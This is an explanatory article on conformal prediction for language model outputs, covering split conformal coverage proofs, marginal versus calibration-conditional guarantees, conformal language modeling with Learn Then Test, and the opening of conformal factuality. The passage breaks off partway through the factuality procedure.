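# What conformal guarantees on language model outputs certify

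## Split conformal prediction and what its probability averages over

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach an error rate to a predictive model's output, regardless of the model's type or accuracy. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s for problems in which the answer is a label or a number, and researchers extended it to language models in the 2020s. The method leaves the language model unchanged and adds a rule for drawing more answers, deleting doubtful claims, or declining to answer. Each rule has a cut-off, chosen using a batch of prompts whose answers someone has already judged. The user gets an output and a probability, such as a list of answers and the statement that the list contains an acceptable one with probability at least 90%.

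The statement is a theorem. Its 90% probability is an average and does not apply to any single question, though a person looking at one answer will naturally read it that way. Split conformal prediction is the simplest method in the family, and its short procedure and proof make it easiest to see what the probability averages over.

### From scored cases to a threshold

Take a language model that answers exam questions with five options each and gives every option a probability. The aim is to return, for a new question, a short list of options that contains the right one at least 90% of the time. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the general procedure. For the exam it comes to this:

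1. Choose a scorer, a function that gives any question and any candidate answer a number without knowing the truth. Here the scorer is one minus the probability that the model gives the option, so a low score means a confident model.
2. Collect n further questions with known right answers. These are the calibration set, and they serve no purpose except to set the threshold. Score the right answer to each.
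3. Pick an error level α, the failure rate one is willing to tolerate. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new question, score all five options and keep every option at or below the threshold. The options that remain are the prediction set.

With n = 19 and α = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. Suppose that score is 0.85. Then the prediction set contains every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. The set has one option if the model gives that option a probability of 0.97, and three if the probabilities are 0.30, 0.30, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05.

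The n+1 in the formula matters when the calibration set is small. With ten cases and α = 0.1, using the ninth smallest score, since nine is 90% of ten, gives a success rate of only 9/11, or about 82%. The formula gives the tenth smallest score instead, which raises the rate to 10/11, or about 91%. With eight cases, the formula gives the ninth smallest score, which does not exist, so by convention the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains everything. A finite threshold therefore requires at least 9 calibration cases for an error level of 10% and at least 99 for an error level of 1%.

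"Split" refers to using separate data to train the scorer and to set the threshold. A model usually does better on its training examples than on new ones, so scores on training examples run low, and a threshold set from them would be too strict for new examples. The same problem would arise if the exam questions used for calibration were also in the language model's training text. Full conformal prediction doesn't split the data, but it refits the model for every candidate answer to every new question, which is infeasible for a large language model.

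### The rank argument

The proof's only assumption about the data is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Questions drawn at random without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable, although they are not independent. A log in which the questions get harder each month is not exchangeable, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

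The right answer to the new question also has a score, although nobody knows that answer yet. Adding this score to the 19 calibration scores makes 20. If no two scores are equal, the new score has a 1 in 20 chance of holding each rank from 1 to 20, because the cases are exchangeable.

The threshold is the 18th smallest calibration score. The new score is at or below it exactly when at most 17 calibration scores are smaller than the new one, which means the new score is among the 18 smallest of the 20 scores. Its 20 possible ranks are equally likely, and 18 of them meet this condition. Since step 4 keeps every option whose score is at or below the threshold, it keeps the right one with probability 18/20, or 90%.

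The same counting argument works for any n. Without ties, the success rate, or coverage, equals ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1). This is at least 1−α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1). Ties among the scores can raise coverage but never lower it.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the scorer is. If each option's score were a random number between 0 and 1 instead of coming from the language model, the threshold would be near 0.9, and the set would keep about nine options in ten, including the right one 90% of the time. The theorem would still hold, but the sets would be useless because they would typically contain four or five of a question's five options. A better scorer gives smaller sets at the same coverage, which is why Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

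The scorer must still be independent of the calibration cases. If a developer compares two candidate models on the calibration set, picks the one with smaller errors, and then uses the same set to compute its threshold, the proof of the 90% guarantee no longer applies. The chosen model did better partly by luck on those particular cases, so its calibration scores are no longer comparable with its score on a new case. Angelopoulos and colleagues include this case as an exercise.

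### Four draws behind one percentage

In the exam example, only the selection of calibration questions and the next question were random. The model's probabilities for the options were fixed, and the answer key was not in dispute. With free text, the model's output and the reference answer can also vary. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) includes a task in which a model writes a report on a chest X-ray and a radiologist's own report serves as the reference. A guarantee in that setting involves four random draws: the calibration set, the next X-ray, the text sampled from the model, and the radiologist's report.

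The probability averages over the calibration set, the new prompt, the model's sampled answers and the reference used to grade them. A developer draws the calibration set once, before release, and the threshold stays fixed after that. The prompt in this case is an X-ray, and the model would probably have written something else about it on another run. The reference can vary too. Another radiologist might have recorded a finding that this one left out, so a generated report can fail against one reference and pass against another. Quach and colleagues account for this in their admission function, the yes-or-no rule for whether a sampled answer is good enough. They define the function as random because it can depend on a random annotated reference.

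Each calibration case has its own prompt, its own sampled answers and its own reference. The new case is simply one more of the same kind, and the rank argument goes through as before, provided that the scores of all these cases are exchangeable. (For free text one cannot run step 4 as it stands, since nobody can score every possible report. Quach and colleagues calibrate the sampling process instead.)

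A marginal guarantee is a probability averaged over all four draws:

P(the output for the new prompt is acceptable) ≥ 1 − α,

with nothing held fixed. It corresponds to a frequency in a rather strange experiment. Collect a new calibration set, with new references. Compute a new threshold. Draw one new prompt, sample the answers, have them graded against one reference, and write down success or failure. Then throw everything away, calibration set included, and start again. In the long run at least 90% of the entries say success. No user ever goes through this experiment. A user lives with one calibration set and often with one prompt, and the average leaves open how the failures are spread over either.

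### Two worlds with the same 90%

Even if we set aside the calibration set and treat the threshold as fixed, at least two very different systems could succeed on exactly 90% of new cases.

In the even world, nine runs in ten give an acceptable output, whatever the user asks.

In the patchy world nine prompts in ten succeed on every run, and the tenth prompt fails on every run.

Resampling has different effects in the two worlds. In the even world, a user who suspects a bad output can run the same prompt again and has a 90% chance of a good one. Only one prompt in a hundred fails twice in a row, and one in a thousand fails three times, so methods that draw several answers and check them can help a lot. In the patchy world, running the prompt again doesn't help. A user with an unlucky prompt can try a hundred times and get a hundred failures, and if the failures all look alike, the user may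 mistake the repetition for confirmation.

An ordinary evaluation, with one run per prompt, cannot distinguish the even world from the patchy one. On 1,000 independently drawn prompts, the number of successes has the same distribution in both worlds and will be about 900. Detecting a difference takes at least two runs per prompt. With two runs, both fail on about 1% of prompts in the even world and on 10% in the patchy one.

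In a third variant, the failures come from the annotation. For each X-ray, the model writes the same report on every run, and one radiologist in ten would write a reference that contradicts it. The marginal probability is still 90%, and resampling the model still wouldn't help, but checking the report against a second radiologist's reference would turn most of the failures into successes.

Real systems presumably lie in between, with some kinds of prompt failing more often than others. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012; "inductive" is his term for "split") gives the example of a predictor that errs for 5% of people overall, but for 10% of men and no women. The 5% figure is correct for the mixed population but not for either group, and Vovk comments that both men and women can be unhappy with calling it the probability of error.

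A procedure can have the same coverage for every question and still be useless. For example, a procedure could return all the options with probability 0.9 and an empty set with probability 0.1. It would include the right answer 90% of the time on every question, but its sets would give no information about which answer is right. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this procedure as their benchmark for a useless one. Without further assumptions about the data, only procedures about as uninformative as this can, in general, achieve exact coverage for each separate prompt.

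### Coverage once the calibration set is fixed

The developer draws the calibration set only once, so how often the system misses the right answer depends partly on the luck of that draw. If the 19 questions happen to be easier than usual for the model, their scores will be low and the threshold will be too strict. The system will then miss the right answer more than 10% of the time for as long as it is used.

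For split conformal prediction, the distribution of coverage over possible calibration sets can be derived exactly if the cases are independent draws from one source and scores have no ties. Each score can be converted into the share of the population that scores at or below it, so the median score becomes 0.5. The n calibration scores then become independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and the threshold becomes the k-th smallest of them, where k is the rank from step 3. This converted threshold equals the coverage, because new cases succeed when they score at or below the original threshold. The k-th smallest of n independent uniform draws has a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, so coverage does too.

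Its mean is k/(n+1), the same number the rank argument gave. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set yields low coverage. This tail is easy to compute from the formula.

| Calibration cases n | Error level α | Rank k | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is more than 5 points below 1−α |
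|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.1 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 20% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 21 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 91 | 0.90 | 0.03 | about 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 901 | 0.90 | 0.01 | under 0.001% |

In the row with 25 cases, the system succeeds 81% of the time averaged over calibration sets, slightly more than the 80% the developer asked for. But 42% of calibration sets leave the actual rate below 80%, and 9% leave it below 70%. A developer who has drawn one of those sets can't tell. The theorem still holds because other calibration sets give rates high enough to keep the average above 80%.

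When prompts share a threshold, their outcomes are correlated. With 19 calibration cases, each new prompt has a 90% chance of success. If the outcomes were independent, the next ten prompts would all succeed with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. The actual probability is 42%, because the calibration set raises or lowers the chance of success on all ten prompts together, so successes and failures tend to cluster. The marginal probability is 90% with or without this correlation.

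The spread shrinks with the square root of n, so four times as many calibration cases cut it in half. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends about 1,000 cases for most purposes because coverage then typically lands between 0.88 and 0.92. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) compares 1,000 calibration points with 100 on synthetic data and finds that at 100 the marginal bounds no longer usefully indicate the coverage one will actually get. Getting 1,000 cases takes little work when the labels already exist, but a lot when a specialist has to read and judge a page of generated text for each one. A reader of any published guarantee on free text should therefore check n before α.

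Testing a system after release adds more noise, because a finite set of prompts gives only an estimate of coverage. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the distribution of the measured rate, a Beta-Binomial, which is wider than the Beta distribution of the coverage itself. With a 90% coverage target, 1,000 calibration cases and 100 test prompts, the standard deviation rises from about 0.01 to about 0.03. A result of 86 successes in 100 therefore does not show that the system is miscalibrated.

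### Marginal and calibration-conditional guarantees

A developer who can't live with a one-in-eleven chance of a 70% system can ask for something else. A calibration-conditional guarantee has two parameters. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen threshold fails on at most a share α of new prompts. Written out, there is one probability inside another:

P( P(output acceptable | calibration set) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

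The outer probability is over calibration sets, and the inner probability is over everything random about the new case. Quach and colleagues state their main result in this form and use δ = 0.05 in all their experiments.

Split conformal prediction can deliver such a guarantee with the same procedure and a slightly more lenient threshold, and Vovk showed how much more lenient it must be. Suppose again that n = 25 and α = 0.2. The standard threshold is the 21st smallest score, which gives coverage below 80% for 42% of calibration sets. Using the 23rd smallest score reduces that to just under 10%, and using the 24th reduces it to under 3%. Prediction sets get larger because more answers pass. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, they grow less, since moving from the 901st smallest score to the 916th is enough for δ = 0.05.

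These figures come from exact binomial probabilities. Vovk also gives a simpler but cruder method, which lowers the nominal error level by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 25 cases, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, this makes the level negative. The exact calculation also requires a minimum number of cases. With 19 cases and α = 0.1, even using the largest calibration score as the threshold gives less than 90% coverage for 13.5% of calibration sets, so no finite threshold achieves δ = 0.1. Achieving it requires 22 cases, and δ = 0.05 requires 29.

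Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. If we know only that a threshold meets α = 0.1 with probability 95%, the thresholds from the other 5% of calibration sets could fail on every case, and the failure rate averaged over calibration sets could reach 14.5%. This doesn't happen in split conformal prediction, because moving the threshold up in rank also raises its average coverage. The marginal guarantee needs only exchangeable cases, while the calibration-conditional one needs independent draws from a single distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that without such draws, the distribution of calibration scores may not converge to the population's, however many scores one collects.

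The inner probability holds the calibration set fixed but still averages over the new prompt, the sampled answer and the reference. The patchy world satisfies a calibration-conditional guarantee with α = 0.1 for any δ, yet the user with the hopeless prompt is no better off. In their appendix on limitations, Quach and colleagues warn that their guarantees need not hold for a particular type of input.

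### A population rate read as a personal one

Some published medical papers mistake the average guarantee for one about the individual patient. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, a June 2024 post by Jessica on a statistics blog at Columbia University, collects misreadings from papers that apply the method to clinical decisions. The first it lists is the belief that conformal prediction provides individualized uncertainty. Its main example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, which objects that standard medical AI optimizes accuracy for a population although every patient is unique, and recommends conformal prediction as a tool "that can produce personalized measures of uncertainty". This is the reverse of what the theorem provides, since a marginal guarantee is a rate for a population.

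The mistake is understandable because the scorer uses information about each patient, so the prediction set is short for some patients and long for others. One reader of the post asked whether it was therefore wrong to apply the result to an individual at all. Jessica replied that the reader could say an observation cannot be classified at the desired level of confidence, as long as nobody takes this for knowledge of the true probability of a label for that observation. She wrote that people confuse using individual information to build the set with coverage that holds for the individual.

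Suppose a diagnostic system returns a single diagnosis for 60% of patients and a longer list for the other 40%. The single diagnoses are right 85% of the time, and the longer lists contain the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.975 = 0.90, as the theorem requires. But a doctor who sees a single diagnosis labeled "90%" will overestimate its chance of being right, which is only 85%. This error is dangerous because she is most likely to stop looking when the list has one entry.

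Another reader, who works with health insurance claims, reported good coverage over long periods and had no complaint about the method for decisions in batches. An insurer deals with the population year after year, so a rate over the population meets its needs. The same reader doubted that one patient has much reason to care about that rate when deciding whether to have an invasive test. Some sceptics make the opposite error, also on Jessica's list, of writing as if conformal methods could offer only an average over calibration sets and test cases. Some versions give separate guarantees for groups named in advance, and for a patient who belongs to a well-chosen group, they come closer to the aim of the *Nature Medicine* commentary.

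## Conformal language modeling: sampling until the set contains an acceptable answer

The scorer could go through all five options of the exam question, but free text has no such list of answers. A language model does, however, write its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a fixed vocabulary. The exam procedure therefore works for each next token, with the vocabulary in place of the five options. But a user wants the whole answer to be right, and a 90% rate per token implies very little about that.

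### Why coverage of single tokens does not carry over

Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and the prediction set at each step contains the right token 90% of the time. If the misses were independent, all 20 sets would contain their right tokens with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. But misses within an answer are not independent, since a model that has misread the question will probably go wrong in several places. Without independence, only the union bound applies. It adds up the failure probabilities to give a limit of 20 × 10% = 200%, which is uninformative because no failure rate can exceed 100%. The sets could capture the whole answer anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time, reaching 90% if all the misses fall in the same answers.

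A per-token rate is also an average over tokens. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, examined a common way of generating text, in which the model draws the next word from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to p. They ran OPT models, an open family with up to 30 billion parameters, on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. With p = 0.9, the group contained the actual next word less than 90% of the time, and the models were most overconfident where they seemed most certain. Consecutive words are not exchangeable, so the researchers repeated the calibration with one random token per sentence and got similar results. The theorem almost applies to that version, but it covers a random token from a random sentence, so a word like "the" counts as much as the name or number on which the answer depends.

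Token sets can also be very large. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Kotla and Kotla (2025) calibrated sets for Gemma-2B, a small open model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. At a coverage target of 90%, the standard sets contained 847 tokens on average. Restricting the vocabulary and sharpening the model's probabilities cut this to 4.3, with a measured coverage of 89.7%. That result needs some caution because Kotla and Kotla chose the amount of sharpening on the same calibration set that they used to fix the threshold. Sharpening alone also gave a coverage of 76.4%, which should not happen if the threshold is recomputed correctly.

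Even a small, valid token set can fail to separate true statements from false ones. For the prompt "The capital of France is", one such set contains "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". All four can begin a true statement, but the last three can just as easily begin a false one.

Token sets can give a valid bound for a whole sequence. *Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez, 2023) extends several partial answers in parallel and calibrates a separate threshold for each step, using only the calibration sequences that passed every earlier threshold. The right sequence then remains among the partial answers after L steps with probability at least (1−α)^L, and the proof doesn't assume the steps are independent. But for 20 steps at 90% each, the bound is the same 12%. A developer who wants 90% for the whole sequence has to set the error level per step at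 about 0.5%.

Deutschmann and colleagues tested their method on adding integers and predicting the product of a chemical reaction, tasks where each problem has a single right answer. Most requests in ordinary language have many acceptable answers in different words, so matching one of them token by token is the wrong test. Deutschmann and colleagues think the method of Quach and colleagues, which works with whole answers, suits such requests better.

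### Sample, reject, stop

Quach and colleagues draw complete answers from the model and calibrate the rule for keeping an answer and for stopping. For each prompt the procedure is:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below a threshold. In the experiments this score is the model's own probability for the text, adjusted for length.
3. Discard it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. The measure here is ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.
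4. Otherwise add the answer to the set and compute a score for the whole set. If the set score reaches the stopping threshold, return the set. If not, go back to step 1, until the budget of draws runs out.

A configuration is one choice of values for the three thresholds. The set score can be almost anything the system can compute without knowing the truth. One version adds up the quality scores of the answers in the set. In one example that used this score for news summaries, the stopping threshold was 1.02. The first summary of an article about hormone treatment scored 0.51, so the procedure sampled another. The second scored 0.91, which brought the total to 1.42, and the procedure returned both. The grader accepted only the first, although the second had the higher score.

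The paper illustrates the advantage of repeated sampling with a simple case in which each draw is acceptable with the same probability p, independently of the others. Getting at least one acceptable answer with probability at least 90% takes four draws if p is 0.5 and seven if p is 0.3. In practice p is unknown and varies between prompts, so the procedure uses the set score as a rough guide to when to stop. The score can mislead. For an article about a cycling scandal, the procedure stopped after two confident summaries raised the score above 1.02, although both lacked main points of the reference.

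As in the patchy world, drawing more samples does not help on a prompt where the model fails every time, and these prompts limit the whole method.

### Calibrating the thresholds with Learn Then Test

The rank argument for split conformal prediction needs a single score for each calibration case, and three interacting thresholds don't provide one. Quach and colleagues therefore use a more general framework, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which treats the choice of a configuration as a series of hypothesis tests.

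Fix one configuration and run it on all n calibration prompts. Count a failure for each prompt whose final set contains no acceptable answer. The hypothesis to be rejected is that this configuration's true failure rate is above α. The p-value is the probability of so few failures if the true rate were exactly α:

p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ observed number of failures).

The configuration passes if p is at most δ. A configuration whose true rate exceeds α passes with probability at most δ, because a low count is even less likely at that rate than at α.

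Suppose n = 200, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. A true failure rate of 20% would produce 40 failures on average. With 30 failures, p is about 0.043 and the configuration passes, but with 31, p is about 0.063 and it doesn't. So one fixed configuration can fail on at most 30 of the 200 prompts, or 15%, to get a guarantee that its failure rate is at most 20%. The five-point margin protects against a calibration set that happens to produce unusually few failures. A configuration whose true failure rate is exactly 15% passes only a little more than half the time. With 1,500 prompts, the highest observed failure rate that passes rises to roughly 18%.

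Ten possible values for each threshold make 1,000 configurations, and if many of them are bad, one will probably pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of tests. With 20 configurations, each must have a p-value of at most 0.0025, which allows at most 24 failures in 200. With 1,000 configurations, the limit is 19, so a developer must observe a failure rate below 10% to claim that the true rate is at most 20%.

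Fixed sequence testing mostly avoids this problem. The developer orders the configurations without looking at the data used for the tests, then tests them in that order, each at the full δ, and stops at the first that fails. The procedure can certify a bad configuration only if the earliest bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Certifying more bad configurations after that doesn't raise the probability of error, since an error has already occurred.

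If an unpromising configuration comes first, the search ends before better ones are tested. Quach and colleagues take their ordering method from *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022). They use part of the calibration data to find the configurations that no other beats on both failure rate and efficiency. They then test these on the remaining data, starting with those most likely to pass.

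The developer may then use the same data to choose among the certified configurations. Quach and colleagues pick the one that best balances set size and unnecessary draws. Unlike in split conformal prediction, this reuse doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because with probability at least 1−δ, every certified configuration meets the target error rate.

### At least one acceptable answer, somewhere in the set

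The resulting guarantee is calibration-conditional, with one probability nested inside another:

P( P(set contains an acceptable answer | calibration set) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability covers the draw of the calibration set, including its sampled answers and references, while the inner one covers the new prompt, its sampled answers and its reference. With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, a developer has at least a 95% chance of getting a configuration that leaves at most 20% of new prompts without an acceptable answer. The draws must be independent, which excludes successive turns of a conversation. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (2024) also aims for at least one acceptable answer, but states its guarantee as a single marginal probability.

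The guarantee does not identify which answer in the set is acceptable. In one example from Quach and colleagues, the model generated 19 summaries of an article about a piece of a boat found off the Oregon coast. The procedure discarded 11 as near-duplicates and returned eight, of which only the last was acceptable. Its quality score was the second lowest of the eight. Many applications would automatically take the top-scored answer from a set, but the guarantee does not apply to that answer alone.

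This makes the set most useful where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) gives the example of generated programs, with an admission function that runs test cases. If the tests are also available when the system runs, software can use them to find a program in the set that passes. A patient given eight different X-ray reports would find it much harder to tell which one is acceptable.

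### The separate guarantee on sentences

A report can be wrong as a whole and still contain correct sentences. Quach and colleagues add a second procedure that takes all the answers in the set, splits them into sentences, and keeps each sentence whose confidence score reaches its own threshold. The guarantee is:

P( P(every kept sentence is correct | calibration set) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A case fails if any kept sentence is incorrect, and it succeeds if no sentences are kept. A threshold that rejects every sentence would therefore be valid, so among the thresholds that pass, the method picks the one that keeps the most sentences on average. Calibration uses all 20 draws for each prompt, even when the stopping rule would have stopped sooner. If no sentence kept from the 20 draws is wrong, none kept from a smaller set of those draws is wrong either, so this guarantee holds whatever the other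 thresholds are.

Both guarantees hold together with probability at least 1−2δ over the calibration set, or 90% for δ = 0.05. The error levels also add up for a single new prompt, so if each is 0.1, the set contains an acceptable answer and all kept sentences are correct with probability at least 80%.

In the paper's radiology examples, the procedure keeps mostly routine sentences. For one X-ray, these include which views the image shows and that the outline of the heart is normal. The procedure leaves out a finding of scarring on the right side, which the reference does not support in that form. For a harder case with an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, it keeps no sentences at all. This is valid because the guarantee limits false statements, not omissions, but the person reading the report learns nothing from it.

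### What "acceptable" meant in three tasks

Quach and colleagues tested the method on models that are now several generations old. This doesn't affect the theorem, but set sizes and achievable error levels depend heavily on the model, so the reported values are out of date.

| Task | Model | When a sampled answer counts as acceptable | Cases for testing configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports (MIMIC-CXR) | Image encoder with GPT2-small | All 14 CheXbert labels match those of the radiologist's report | about 3,130 |
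| News summaries (CNN/DM) | T5-XL, about 3 billion parameters | ROUGE-L of at least 0.35 with the human summary | about 1,500 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | LLaMA-13B with 32 examples in the prompt | Exact match with a listed answer, ignoring articles, capitals and punctuation | about 2,930 |

CheXbert is a model that reads a report and labels each of 14 conditions as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. Under the radiology rule, a single label that differs makes the report unacceptable. But the labels do not distinguish left from right, so the rule can miss errors about which side a condition is on. In the first X-ray example, the model placed scarring on the wrong side, and the rule accepted the report.

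The rule for summaries depends on wording. The acceptable summary of the boat story and the first one drawn both report that part of a boat, probably from the 2011 tsunami in Japan, was found off Oregon, and that biologists consider the environmental threat small. They differ by only a few words, but the acceptable one scored above 0.35 and the other below. For individual sentences, in both reports and summaries, the rule required a ROUGE-L of at least 0.4 with some sentence of the reference. The guarantee applies to whatever the rule accepts. Quach and colleagues prove that it also holds for true acceptability if the rule never accepts a bad answer, but an automatic grader can easily accept one.

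### Results with a budget of 20 draws

In all three tasks, the limit was 20 draws per prompt and δ was 0.05. The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times, each time randomly splitting the data into 10% for ordering the configurations, 20% for testing them and 70% for measuring the outcome. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. These averages don't quite test the nested guarantee, because δ limits the share of calibration sets that lead to an excessive failure rate, and the published curves show only the mean and standard deviation across trials.

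The experiments compared four set scores. The simplest counted the draws and did not use the model's probabilities, so calibration chose a fixed number of draws for every prompt. A variant also discarded near-duplicates. The third scored a set by its best answer, and the fourth by the sum of its answers' scores. All four kept the failure rate within the target. On trivia questions, the best-answer and sum scores produced sets that were on average less than half as large as those from simple counting. For the longer texts, counting produced sets of comparable size, but the best-answer score usually led to fewer unnecessary draws.

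So the scorer changed the size of the sets but not their validity, as with the random scorer in the exam example. Likewise, for sentences, a separate classifier recovered more of the reference than the language model's own probabilities did, within the same limit on false sentences.

The comparison covers only error levels that the method could reach with 20 draws. In the worked X-ray examples the listed error level is 0.7, so the guarantee allows up to 70% of X-rays to end with no acceptable report. (A caption next to one of them puts the chance of failure at no more than 0.3, which doesn't match the listed level.) "Valid" here means only that the failure rate stays within the stated limit, even when that limit is high.

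### When no configuration is good enough

If 25% of prompts yield no acceptable answer in 20 draws, no configuration can bring the failure rate below 25%, because thresholds only choose among the answers drawn. With a target failure rate of 20%, Learn Then Test will very probably certify no configuration, in which case the method of Quach and colleagues returns a null result. They point out that the algorithm is still valid when this happens, even though one can't use it.

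The lowest achievable failure rate depends on the model, the sampling budget and the admission function. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) objects that the underlying model's accuracy limits the coverage conformal language modeling can reach, and proposes estimating the total probability of answers not yet drawn. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls the ceiling on coverage the matchability rate, the share of prompts whose reference answer appears among the samples. Adding an entry for "any other answer" to the set formally raises coverage past such a ceiling, but gives the user no further correct answer. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) notes that the real remedies are to draw more samples, draw them differently, or group the answers differently.

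If the calibration set leaves out prompts that the model cannot answer, the guarantee holds only for prompts that it can, and nobody can tell in advance which these are. Deutschmann and colleagues calculated the effect on overall coverage for one of their two methods. For chemical reactions, five candidate sequences included the right one 64% of the time. A threshold calibrated on just those cases kept the right one in 95% of them, so overall coverage was the product, about 61%.

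Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, keep the hopeless prompts in. Their method, from March 2026, draws 20 answers for each prompt and returns those above a single confidence threshold. A prompt with no acceptable answer among the 20 counts as a failure at every threshold. The number of such prompts divided by n+1 is what they call the minimum risk level. If it exceeds the target α, they regard the target as infeasible. Otherwise they choose the strictest threshold for which

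(failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 200 and α = 0.2, this allows 39 failures. If 30 prompts are hopeless, the minimum risk level is 30/201, or about 15%, and the threshold may fail on only nine of the 170 prompts that the model can answer. The hopeless prompts thus make the sets larger for everyone else. Learn Then Test with δ = 0.05 would allow 30 failures in total, so a configuration would have to succeed on every answerable prompt. The difference arises because Li and colleagues aim only for a marginal guarantee. (Strictly, their rule needs α to exceed the minimum risk level by 1/(n+1), a gap of no importance at their sample sizes.)

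The experiments used six question-answering datasets and five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3-14B. An answer counted as acceptable if a similarity model scored it at least 0.7 against the reference answer. Coverage usually missed its target below the minimum risk level and met it or came very close above that level. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, with diminishing returns, while stricter similarity thresholds generally raised it. Here too, changing parts of the scorer altered the size of the sets but had little effect on coverage.

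Li and colleagues also merge nearly identical answers, but they do this after calibration, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In principle, merging could keep a version that the grader rejects and drop one that it accepts. Quach and colleagues' similarity check is part of the calibrated configuration, so the failure count already includes its errors.

The 2026 method can judge a target feasible when it is not. Suppose that 21% of all prompts are hopeless, so no set drawn from the 20 samples can reach 80% coverage. About a third of calibration sets of 200 prompts will still contain 39 or fewer hopeless ones. The rule then finds a threshold for α = 0.2, and the system goes into use with a target it cannot meet. Learn Then Test makes this mistake only when there are 30 or fewer failures, which happens for about 2% of calibration sets. *SAFER* (2025) has a similar protection. It computes an upper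 confidence bound on the share of prompts without an acceptable answer, increases the number of draws until the bound is below α, and abstains if the largest permitted number is not enough.

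## Conformal factuality: deleting claims until what remains is correct

Sampling can miss its target because some prompts never yield an acceptable answer. Deletion avoids this problem because a system can always remove the whole answer, and an answer without claims contains no errors. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses this fact in a method that splits one answer from the model into claims and deletes those with low confidence scores. The user gets a single shortened answer instead of several to choose from. Quach and colleagues' sentence procedure also aims for every kept sentence to be correct, but it pools sentences from up to 20 draws and needs a hypothesis test to certify its threshold, while the rank argument is enough for a single answer.

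### Correctness as entailment

Conformal prediction produces sets rather than paragraphs of text. Mohri and Hashimoto connect the two through entailment, calling an output correct if a reference text entails it. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born, their reference is "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky", which entails that he was born in Kentucky and that he was born in the United States, but not that he was born in Idaho.

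Every possible output y then has a set attached to it, which contains all the statements that entail it:

E(y) = {y′ : y′ entails y}.

The output is correct exactly when the reference belongs to E(y). Making an output vaguer enlarges this set, because more facts would make the output true. A birth at any address in Kentucky entails "born in Kentucky", but only a few of those addresses entail "born on Sinking Spring Farm". An output with no claims has the largest set, since any statement entails it. Vagueness therefore acts like the more lenient threshold that enlarged the list of exam options. Nobody has to list the members of these sets, because the output itself represents them.

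The reference can be much broader than one line, such as all Wikipedia pages related to the prompt or everything one can find through Google, both of which Mohri and Hashimoto mention. An expert, a crowd worker or an automatic fact checker can judge entailment, and the theorem holds for any of them that accepts the empty output. The choice does affect which claims survive. A judge who uses only the one-line Lincoln reference would reject the claim that he was the 16th president, because his birthplace does not entail it.

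### The lowest safe threshold of an answer

The procedure closely follows the one for the exam:

1. For each calibration prompt, the model writes an answer, and a splitter (in the experiments, GPT-4 with a suitable prompt) breaks it into short claims.
2. The scorer gives each claim a number without knowing the truth.
3. The grader labels each claim true or false, and the developer finds the answer's lowest safe threshold, the lowest cut-off at which no false claim survives there or at any higher cut-off.
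4. The developer sorts these n values and takes the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold.
5. For a new prompt, the system writes, splits and scores an answer in the same way, deletes the claims below the threshold, and merges the rest into prose.

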